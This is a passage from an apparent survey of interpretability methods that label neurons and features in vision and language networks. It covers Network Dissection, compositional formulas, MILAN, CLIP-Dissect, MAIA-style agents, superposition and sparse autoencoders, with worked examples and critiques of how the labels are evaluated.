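Bau and colleagues checked their labels on a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes. AlexNet is an image network from 2012 with five convolutional layers. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, describes the procedure. In an earlier study, people had written short descriptions of each unit after looking at its top image patches. New raters checked these descriptions, and a unit counted as interpretable if they found its description valid. Raters then saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, together with either the human description or the label from Network Dissection. Without knowing which it was, they voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches.

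| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The first layer scored poorly largely because Broden has few labels that suit its units besides colours and textures. The edge filter from the beach-and-street classifier would also score poorly, since Broden has no label for "brighter on the right". In the top layer, raters accepted 75 per cent of the method's labels for object units but only 39 per cent for texture units, for which they accepted 96 per cent of human labels.

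The 71 per cent applies only to units that people had already interpreted, which leaves out 62 of the 256 in that layer. The raters also saw only the strongest patches for each unit, so they could confirm that a label fitted those patches but not that it held for weaker activations. Some disagreements are hard to settle this way. For one unit in the fourth layer, the method chose "crosswalk" and people wrote "horizontal lines", but photographs of crosswalks fit both labels.

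### Rotating the units

Labelling single units makes most sense if they are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had suggested that the mixtures are just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

At each position in an image, the layer outputs 256 activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. Rotating the space gives every point new coordinates, each of which is a weighted mixture of the old ones. In two dimensions, suppose that unit A outputs 3 on dogs and 0 on cars, and unit B outputs 0 on dogs and 3 on cars. A 45-degree rotation produces two new units:

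$$\frac{A-B}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2}$$

The unit on the left outputs 2.1 on dogs and −2.1 on cars, so it could still be labeled a dog detector. The unit on the right outputs 2.1 on both, so labeling it "dog" or "car" would miss half of what activates it. With 256 units, a random rotation mixes a little of almost every original unit into each new one.

No information is lost, because the rest of the network can begin by undoing the rotation. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output, $g$ the rest of the network and $Q$ the rotation, then

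$$g\big(Q^{\top}Qf(x)\big)=g\big(f(x)\big)$$

and every prediction stays the same. If any direction in the space were as interpretable as any other, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original. It had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on ImageNet objects, and the number fell sharply in both. They also tested whether the network could be trained to use a rotated layer without undoing the rotation. After they retrained the layers above it, accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without.

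The rotated layer also provides a control for the labelling method. A search through 1,197 concepts will find some matches by luck, but the random mixtures went through the same search and did much worse. In BERT, by contrast, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random mixtures about as often as in single neurons. BERT is a different kind of network, but the results may also differ partly because the annotators saw only the top sentences, while IoU is computed over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose top patches consistently look like heads, but its IoU for heads is lower than the best single unit's.

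There is good evidence that AlexNet's units line up with Broden's concepts more often than random directions do. That evidence is about the layer as a whole, so the label on any particular unit could still be wrong. It also doesn't show that units are the best things to label. Random directions are a weak baseline, and a search for meaningful directions might find some that match concepts better than any unit does. The rotated network is exactly as accurate as the original, so a network can work well without readable units. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues describe the interpretable units found so far as "just a hint" that deep networks may not be completely opaque.

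### What changes the number of detectors

Because the method is automatic, researchers can use it to compare many networks. Zhou and colleagues rank five designs by the number of unique detectors in their last convolutional layers. ResNet has the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. But a larger layer has more chances to match a new concept, and ResNet-152's last layer has about four times as many units as VGG-16's. VGG ranks first when they divide unique detectors by units.

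An experiment with AlexNet isolates the effect of width somewhat better. Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original network's, and the number of unique detectors rose. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or more concepts may not help it classify scenes.

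Networks trained on scenes have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because recognising a kitchen involves recognising the things in it. Networks that learn without human labels, for example by putting shuffled image pieces back in order, have many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since it never receives colour as input.

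Retraining can change the concept a unit detects, so its label needs checking again after any further training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Only 139 of the 256 units in its layer kept their concept.

*Batch normalisation*, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the layer's axes to rotate as training proceeds, which would have an effect like that of the random rotations. Batch normalisation can't always be so harmful, though, since ResNet uses it throughout and still came first.

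### What a single concept leaves out

A unit can only get a label that is in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, for which Broden has no label. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools might seem to have no meaning even though Broden includes "chair", because the unit would cover so little of each chair that its score might fall below the cut-off.

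The method also uses only the strongest activations, and a label can change when the activation threshold is loosened. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit selective for paintings and another selective for horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown". They defend the strict threshold because it brings out what is distinctive about each unit. That is fair, but the label "horse" then describes only a small part of the unit's activity.

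La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and gave each range its own label, which could combine up to three concepts. In ResNet-18, 93 per cent of the labels for the weakest range were generic ones such as "black or blue or grey". An untrained network, whose activations are effectively random, gets the same kind of label in every range, so these labels probably mean nothing. No unit in their sample had a generic label in the strongest range.

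The middle ranges are more informative. Unit 455 responds to streets throughout, in more specific settings as the activation rises. Unit 368 has unrelated labels in different ranges, including a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 units and judged that only about 15 per cent respond to related concepts at every level of activation, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. The result may help explain why people in Zimmermann and colleagues' study could hardly predict how a unit would respond to slightly weaker examples.

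A third limit is that each unit gets only one concept. A polysemantic unit may respond about equally to dogs and cars, but Network Dissection labels it with whichever concept has the higher IoU.

### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let a label combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One of their units in ResNet-18 gets the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The earlier example, in which "water" scored 0.053, can show how such a formula might come about. Suppose the annotators also marked 1,000 pixels as "river", all of them separate from "water", and the unit's mask covers 250 of these. The overlap grows to 550 pixels:

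$$\text{IoU(water OR river)}=\frac{550}{1000+6000-550}\approx 0.085$$

Now suppose that 2,000 of the 6,000 water and river pixels are blue, and that the unit's mask covers none of them. Excluding them shrinks the concept without reducing the overlap:

$$\text{IoU((water OR river) AND NOT blue)}=\frac{550}{1000+4000-550}\approx 0.124$$

There are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas use *beam search*. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept and operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a chosen length.

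The mean IoU for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some labels changed substantially. Network Dissection labels unit 106 a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The longest formula for the unit scores 0.17 and includes pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, so the unit seems to respond to sports fields in general. The formulas also distinguish units that had shared a label. With single concepts, 15 of the layer's 512 units had the label "pool table".

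A higher IoU doesn't prove that an explanation is better, because a search over longer formulas also includes all the shorter ones, so the best score would rise somewhat even if the added concepts meant nothing. La Rosa and colleagues found that formulas of three concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08 on their version of the test, but the share of the unit's mask that the label accounted for rose only from 14 to 15 per cent.

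The formulas may be more useful for showing what kind of unit each one describes. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned some meaningful combination, while 31 per cent were polysemantic. A formula can also help identify a concept that is missing from the vocabulary. One unit was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no entry. But a person has to notice the connection, and Network Dissection was supposed to replace the human viewer.

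Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. A unit labelled as detecting water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", so they coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole. The prediction changed to "grotto". The same edit caused errors in several other networks, which suggests that they had all learned a bias in the training photographs. This result is good evidence that the label captured something relevant. However, colouring the water may affect many units at once, so switching off the labelled unit is a more direct test of its role.

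The same search works on text if words take the place of visual concepts. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The formula for one neuron was mostly the presence of "nobody" in the second sentence. When they paired a sentence about three women preparing a meal with "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly labeled the pair a contradiction. A neuron can be easy to label because it follows a crude rule like this, and the network's predictions tended to be less accurate when neurons with high IoU were active. The image classifier showed the opposite pattern.

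### Dataset-based labelling in 2025 and 2026

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron labels, notes that both Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's method need datasets with annotated regions and apply mainly to convolutional networks. The second vision model in the 2020 study could annotate only a fixed list of concepts, but La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use a model that can annotate any concept a person types in. This model still marks regions, so the program can compute an IoU. Other methods instead have another model describe a unit in a sentence.

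On a scene classifier, labels based on regions marked by the model scored about as well as labels based on human annotations. In the strongest of five activation ranges, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model and 0.070 with human annotators. Although the scores were similar, the two sets of labels shared only 56 per cent of their concepts in this range. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player", and others come from errors, such as the model marking vertical tanks as arcade machines.

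The new method is most useful where no suitable annotations exist. When La Rosa and Gilpin labelled a classifier of bird species using an annotated dataset of everyday scenes, one of the best-scoring labels was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, higher than the score of ResNet-152's train detector. The unit may well be active on pool tables, but this doesn't help explain how the network tells birds apart. They also labelled the classifier using bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts. In a study with 100 participants, these labels received an average relevance rating of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for the labels from the scene dataset.

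A person still has to supply the list of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest inspecting the results and adding whatever seems to be missing. One unit was labelled "trade name" until they added concepts for shops and shop windows, which raised its IoU. They argue that adding concepts can't corrupt the labels, because the search ignores any that fit worse than the existing ones. But a person who adds only the concepts they expect to find may miss an unexpected one that fits better.

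La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a fixed length. On Broden, beam search missed the best formula for 9 per cent of the units they tested in ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet-161. This lowered the scores only slightly. Where the two methods disagreed on ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the new algorithm.

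Some labels changed more in wording than in score. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't be used to test this. The optimal formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", has the same IoU without making that claim. The May 2026 revision of the paper still takes the top 0.5 per cent of activations and treats a unit with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable. It covers only convolutional networks and leaves transformers to future work.

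## Sentence labels written by other models

Some units don't fit any prepared list of concepts very well. One unit in a scene classifier is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. AND, OR and NOT can't express "near", although a person could describe the unit in a short phrase. Several methods therefore use a second model to write the description.

### MILAN

The grass unit is an example from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022). The paper's method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly and masks everything except the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1 per cent. A captioning model then describes what those regions have in common.

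Ordinary caption datasets describe the whole scene in a single photograph, so Hernandez and colleagues collected their own. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks, showed each unit's image regions to three crowdworkers, and asked what the regions shared. They trained the captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions to estimate $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to the exemplars $E$.

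Simply choosing the most probable description would favour phrases that suit almost any unit. MILAN corrects for this with a small language model, trained on the same descriptions without the images, which estimates how likely people are to use $d$ for any unit at all. The chosen description should have the highest *pointwise mutual information* with the exemplars:

$$\text{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$$

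Suppose that a unit responds to tigers and zebras. "Object" has a probability of 0.5 given the exemplars, but its base rate is 0.4. "Striped fur" has a probability of only 0.2, against a base rate of 0.01. With natural logarithms, the scores are

$$\ln 0.5-\ln 0.4\approx 0.22\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 0.2-\ln 0.01\approx 3.0$$

People are only 1.25 times as likely to say "object" about this unit as about units in general, but 20 times as likely to say "striped fur", so the unit gets the more specific label, "striped fur".

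In practice, subtracting the whole base-rate term produces clumsy descriptions, because it penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply the term by 0.2 and apply it only to the 50 best candidates from the captioning model. With this much weaker correction, "object" would score −0.51 and "striped fur" −0.69 in the tiger-and-zebra example, so the vague label would win. "Striped fur" would need a probability of about 0.24 to score higher.

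Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by training it on all but one of their networks, then comparing its descriptions of the remaining network's units with those written by people. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Network and training images | Mu and Andreas's formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
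| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The base-rate term helped on every network, but only barely on the last. The comparison puts the formulas at a disadvantage, since a string of concepts and operators doesn't read much like a human sentence.

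A high score here means that MILAN imitates the crowdworkers well, but they may have been wrong about the unit, since they saw only the image regions that activated it most strongly. Hernandez and colleagues call the test a sanity check rather than direct evidence of reliability. Some of MILAN's mistakes are obvious. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit for dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

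### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids collecting human descriptions by using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a similarity score. CLIP is trained so that this score is high when an image and a text belong together.

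The method needs a network, a collection of images and a list of words. The images don't need annotations, and Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. A program calculates the similarity between every word and every image, records the unit's average activation on each image, and looks for the word whose similarities best follow the activations. Here is an invented example with four photographs and two words:

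| Photograph | Unit's activation | Similarity to "umbrella" | Similarity to "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasol on a beach | 4.0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Dog on a beach | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Umbrella in a street | 3.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Cars in a street | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The similarities for "umbrella" are high where the unit is active and low elsewhere, so the unit gets that label without anyone having to mark the umbrellas. The labels still come from a list, but adding one only requires typing another word.

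How the match is measured makes a large difference. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best of the four measures Oikarinen and Weng tried resembles MILAN's. It gives more weight to images that are more likely to be among the unit's top examples, and subtracts a weighted base rate for the word.

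Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output neurons, whose correct labels are the names of the network's classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, 267 of the 365 class names also appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect chose the exact class name for 58 per cent of these 267 neurons, compared with 44 per cent for Network Dissection, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's annotations.

They also compared labels with class names on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a model that scores how similar two phrases are in meaning. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 and MILAN 0.28. CLIP-Dissect's score fell to 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words instead of 20,000, and to 0.37 with the full list but images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. A poor label may therefore result from the word list or the images.

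Output neurons are easy to label because training ties each one to a named category, and CLIP is good at recognising such categories. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels were a good match 65.5 per cent of the time. The method takes only four minutes to label every unit in five layers of ResNet-50.

### Describe-and-Dissect

A single word from a list is often too crude for units in the middle of a network. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, get longer descriptions by combining three general-purpose models, none of which needs further training:

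1. *Describe.* Take the images that activate the unit most, including close-up crops of the active regions, and have BLIP, a captioning model, write a caption for each.
2. *Summarise.* Give the captions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and ask for five descriptions of what most of them have in common.
3. *Select.* Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, make ten images from each description. Run all 50 through the network and rank them by the unit's activation.

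The winning description is mainly the one whose images rank highest. The program averages the squared ranks of each candidate's five best images, and a lower average is better. For example, ranks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 give 20.6, while ranks of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 give 56.4. The final score also includes how closely the generated images resemble the originals, as measured by CLIP.

The generated images help separate concepts that often occur together. If every exemplar shows a shark in blue water, the captions can't show whether the unit responds to sharks or to water, but a generated image of blue water without a shark might. This works only if the image generator leaves out the shark and the unit responds to generated images as it does to photographs.

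In a crowdsourced study, raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's description of a unit as the best more than twice as often as the strongest rival method's. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) later compared Describe-and-Dissect with CLIP-Dissect and found mixed results. One test measured how reliably images generated from a label activated the unit more than control images did, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On four ResNets, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.87 to 0.90 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.77 to 0.85. Describe-and-Dissect did better on a second test, which measured how well a unit's activation on an image correlates with the image's similarity to the label. Neither method is clearly better, and the raters may have preferred Describe-and-Dissect partly because a full description is nicer to read than a single word.

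Zaigrajew and colleagues' own method, LINE, repeats the selection step in a loop. In each round, a small language model receives a list of concepts with their scores and generates a new one. An image generator then makes five pictures of the new concept, and its score is the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model generates a broader concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones. One unit was first labeled "pool table", but during the loop it responded more strongly to weightlifting.

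LINE scored 0.93 to 0.97 on the same four ResNets. The test favors LINE because it chooses labels whose generated images activate the unit, which is also what the test measures. On the correlation measure, LINE came first on the two ResNets trained on ImageNet, but Describe-and-Dissect scored higher on the two trained on scenes.

### MAIA

All these methods follow a fixed procedure. A human researcher who suspected that a unit responded to bow ties would test it with pictures of bow ties on different wearers, perhaps remove a bow tie from a photograph, and use the results to choose the next test. MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, works this way. It uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to write short Python programs that run experiments on a unit. GPT-4V then uses the results to revise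 its hypothesis and write the next program, until it produces a final description and a short label.

The programs can call several tools. One fetches the 15 ImageNet images that activate the unit most, and MAIA often starts there. Others generate images from a prompt or edit existing ones. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a picture of a horse to see whether the activation changed. Another tool passes images to a separate GPT-4V instance with no record of the earlier experiments, so that the current hypothesis doesn't influence its description.

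Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: a ResNet-152, a vision transformer called DINO, and CLIP's image encoder. They also had MILAN label the units, and human experts labelled a quarter of them using the same tools as MAIA. The test measures how well a label predicts the unit's response to new images:

1. For each label, GPT-4 writes seven image prompts that should activate the unit strongly and seven unrelated ones. Three labels per unit give 42 prompts.
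2. A second copy of GPT-4 receives one label at a time and picks, from all 42, the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
3. DALL-E 3, an image generator, turns the prompts into images, and the researchers record the unit's activations.

Pooling the prompts can expose incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but one method labels it "trains". A dog prompt from another method may be among the seven prompts that fit this label worst. The dog picture then activates the unit strongly, which counts against the label. But if all three methods miss the dogs, the pool contains no dog prompt and the omission goes undetected.

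MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's on all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels. The results were similar for artificial units that Rott Shaham and colleagues had built to respond to a known concept. But they found that MAIA still needs human supervision, because it is prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from very few images.

Later agents use much of the same design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments in its code. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with one agent coordinating others that find and explain features.

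*AnyBottle* (2026) labels features from sparse autoencoders with a MAIA-style agent, which runs on vision-language models small enough for a researcher's own computer. Its instructions recommend small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and tell the agent to stop once it is confident. After 25 rounds, another prompt tells it to conclude. These instructions are understandable for a model with limited room for text and images, but they make the two weaknesses that Rott Shaham and colleagues reported more worrying, because an agent that becomes confident and stops after two images has barely tested its label.

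### Features in language and multimodal models

Text has no equivalent of Broden with every relevant property of a sentence already marked. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (Mondal, Garodia and colleagues, 2024) used language models to annotate a set of Amazon reviews. The models proposed descriptors such as "color" and "sound", which the researchers grouped by meaning. A language model then judged whether each review discussed each descriptor. The researchers labelled each BERT neuron with the descriptors that were common among the 1 per cent of reviews that activated it most.

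Mondal and colleagues report a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent for the two highest-ranked descriptors per neuron, so most of these descriptors were right but they missed half of those that applied. The labels overlapped by 95 per cent between two halves of the dataset, but both halves consisted of Amazon reviews. Neuron 221's apparent meaning might also have been consistent between two halves of the Quora questions, but it changed on Wikipedia.

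In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied a very short version of this procedure to LLaVA-MORE, a multimodal model that connects a Llama language model to CLIP's image encoder so that it can accept images as well as text. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that had changed when the language model was adapted to images, and focused on those that were more active on questions about spatial relations.

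To label a feature, a program selects up to five of the samples that activate it most, each consisting of an image and some text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, receives these in a single request and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for …". The model then gets new samples, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and marks whether each one fits the description. A person briefly reviews the results.

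The score for this check is the F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of samples marked as fitting that really activate the feature) with recall $R$ (the share of activating samples that the model marked as fitting):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the model marks four of five activating samples and one of five random samples, then $P$, $R$ and the F1 are all 0.8. Naghashyar and colleagues report 0.8 for "facing direction relations", 0.8 for "beside or next to relations between objects" and 0.7 for "top of relations".

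These scores are less impressive than they look. With equal numbers of activating and random samples, a model that marked every sample as fitting would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The random samples are also easy to reject because they come from a general collection of questions about photographs. "Spatial relations" might separate the two groups about as well as "facing direction relations", so the check can't show that the more specific label is right. A harder test would use other spatial questions as negative samples.

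In early results, adding heat maps showing where parts of the model attend typically raised the F1 by about 0.2. The heat maps are included with both the samples used to write the description and those used to check it, so some of the gain may come from the samples being easier to mark rather than from better labels.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) use the same labelling procedure, but describe it as "a qualitative validation layer" and rely mostly on other evidence. When they removed one LLaVA-MORE feature associated with "above" from the model's calculations, accuracy on examples of that relation fell by 15.5 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions about images fell by only 0.1. This is good evidence that the feature matters for that relation, and it doesn't depend on anything GPT-4o-mini wrote.

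A label like "facing direction relations" doesn't specify whether the relation has to be in the image or in the question about it. In another experiment, Batra and colleagues kept the text given to PaliGemma 2, a multimodal model from Google, the same and replaced the image. Features for reading text in images lost 37 per cent of their average activation when the new image was plain grey, but spatial features lost only 8 per cent, and only 13 per cent when it was random noise. Batra and colleagues conclude that the features depend on the image, which is true to some extent, but most of the spatial features' activation evidently did not need the right picture. The question's wording can't be the whole explanation either, because they had already excluded features that stopped activating when neutral wording replaced the spatial question.

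### Strong activations and habits of description

Most of these labels describe what activates a unit most strongly. MILAN uses 15 images per unit, and the multimodal procedure uses at most five samples. CLIP-Dissect uses every image but gives less weight to those that activate the unit weakly, and LINE searches for whatever produces the highest activation. MAIA could investigate weaker responses, but it usually starts with the top 15 images, and the test of its labels uses images meant to activate the unit as much as possible. In Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's experiment, people who studied strongly activating images had trouble with slightly weaker examples, and a model working from the same images has no obvious advantage.

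Zaigrajew and colleagues' correlations suggest that the labels do give little information about the rest of a unit's activation range. For each of the four methods they compared, the average correlation between a unit's activation on an image and the image's similarity to the unit's label was below 0.1 on every network. The correlations may be low partly because the model measuring similarity is imprecise, or because most images are unrelated to any particular label. Still, a label such as "detects umbrellas" is likely to be wrong quite often as a prediction of how a unit responds to ordinary photographs.

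A language model will also write a sentence about nearly anything. Network Dissection can leave a unit unlabelled, but GPT-4o-mini's instructions are to write one short, specific description without hedging, so it would presumably describe random mixtures of neurons as readily as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did. If a unit responds to two unrelated things, the description will often omit one of them, as happened with the cupcakes.

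The wording of a label also depends on the model that writes it. Oikarinen and Weng say MILAN's descriptions are often too generic, while Zaigrajew and colleagues find them too specific to capture broad concepts. Both may be right about different units, since MILAN learned from crowdworkers how much detail to give and applies that level to every unit. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect tends to choose higher-level concepts than the unit warrants.

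The edge filter from the beach-and-street classifier would be hard for a captioning model like BLIP to label. Captions usually name objects and rarely include descriptions like "brighter on the right than on the left."

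## Neurons, directions and learned features as the things labelled

Network Dissection, MILAN and MAIA all label single units. Units are convenient because each one is easy to locate in the network. But AlexNet worked just as well after a rotation turned its units into far less readable mixtures, so units may not be the best things to label. Researchers have also labelled directions in a layer's activations, features learned by a second network, separate strands of one neuron's weights, and the state of a whole layer at a single moment.

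### More features than units

Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is *superposition*, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in toy networks in 2022. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units, so the features have to overlap.

Suppose that a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and the network has to keep track of sand, water and road. There aren't enough units for one each, but a plane has room for three directions 120 degrees apart:

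$$\text{sand}=(0.87,\;0.5)\qquad\text{water}=(-0.87,\;0.5)\qquad\text{road}=(0,\;-1)$$

A photograph of a desert contains only sand, so the units output 0.87 and 0.5. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. The reading is 1 for sand and −0.5 for both water and road. ReLU then replaces the negative readings with zero, so two units can represent three features without error as long as only one is present.

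A photograph of a beach shows sand and water, and adding their directions gives the two units activations of 0 and 1. The readings for sand and water each fall to 0.5. If the photograph also shows a road, the three directions cancel out and both units output zero, as they would for a photograph with none of these features. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

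Suppose somebody labels the second unit from its exemplars. It outputs 0.5 for sand, 0.5 for water and 1 for both, so the top photographs would show beaches. The label "beach" would leave out the deserts and lakes that also activate the unit. The first unit's label would be "sand". Neither label covers roads, although the next layer can detect them.

But a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that a layer uses superposition. Rotating the axes of a dog unit and a car unit by 45 degrees also produces a unit that responds equally to both, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature.

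### Directions for named concepts

Labelling directions instead of units is one way to capture a feature like "road" that unit labels can miss. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues published a method for finding the direction for a concept that somebody has already named. They called this direction a *concept activation vector*. For "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and records a layer's activations on both sets. The researcher then trains a linear classifier, which gives a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

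Kim and colleagues used these vectors to measure whether a concept matters for a class such as "zebra". Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations on photograph $x$, and $g$ the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. A small step along $v$ raises the score if

$$\nabla g\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v>0$$

and the test reports the share of zebra photographs for which this is true.

With this method, a person chooses a label and then finds a direction for it, whereas MILAN generates a label for a given unit. The method therefore can't find a concept that nobody thought of. The direction also depends on the comparison photographs. In the example with two units, comparing sand with an even mixture of water and road gives (0.87, 0.5), the direction the network uses for sand. Comparing sand with water alone gives (1, 0), which separates the two but isn't the direction the network uses for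 sand.

A classifier can also separate almost any two small sets of photographs, even if they don't differ in an interesting way. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the fit with different random photographs and discarded concepts whose results were no different from those of random directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need named concepts. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time out of a large set, often called a dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations. The encoder turns the layer's activations $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into activations:

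$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad\qquad\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is a penalty, usually the sum of the strengths in $z$, which keeps most of them at zero. A popular variant called TopK instead keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

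For the two-unit layer, a dictionary of sand, water and road can rebuild a desert exactly with one feature at strength 1, which gives a penalty of $\alpha$. It can rebuild a beach exactly with sand and water at strength 1 each, which gives a penalty of $2\alpha$. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, (0, 1), it can rebuild the beach with that direction alone, and the penalty falls to $\alpha$. Training would therefore favour a "beach" feature, although the network in the example represents only sand and water. A dictionary feature can be a convenient summary of the activations even if the original network doesn't use it.

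The learned features are numbered columns with no names. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low if nobody could read the directions. As with a unit, a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they share. The resulting labels have the same weaknesses as other labels based on exemplars, including the risk of naming something that merely accompanies the real cause of the activation.

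Even so, the resulting features can be readable in both image and language models. In Colin and colleagues' clicking test, people located such features in vision transformers at rates well above chance. Some features also affect a model's behaviour, such as the feature for "above" that Batra and colleagues removed from LLaVA-MORE.

### Whether the features are found or made

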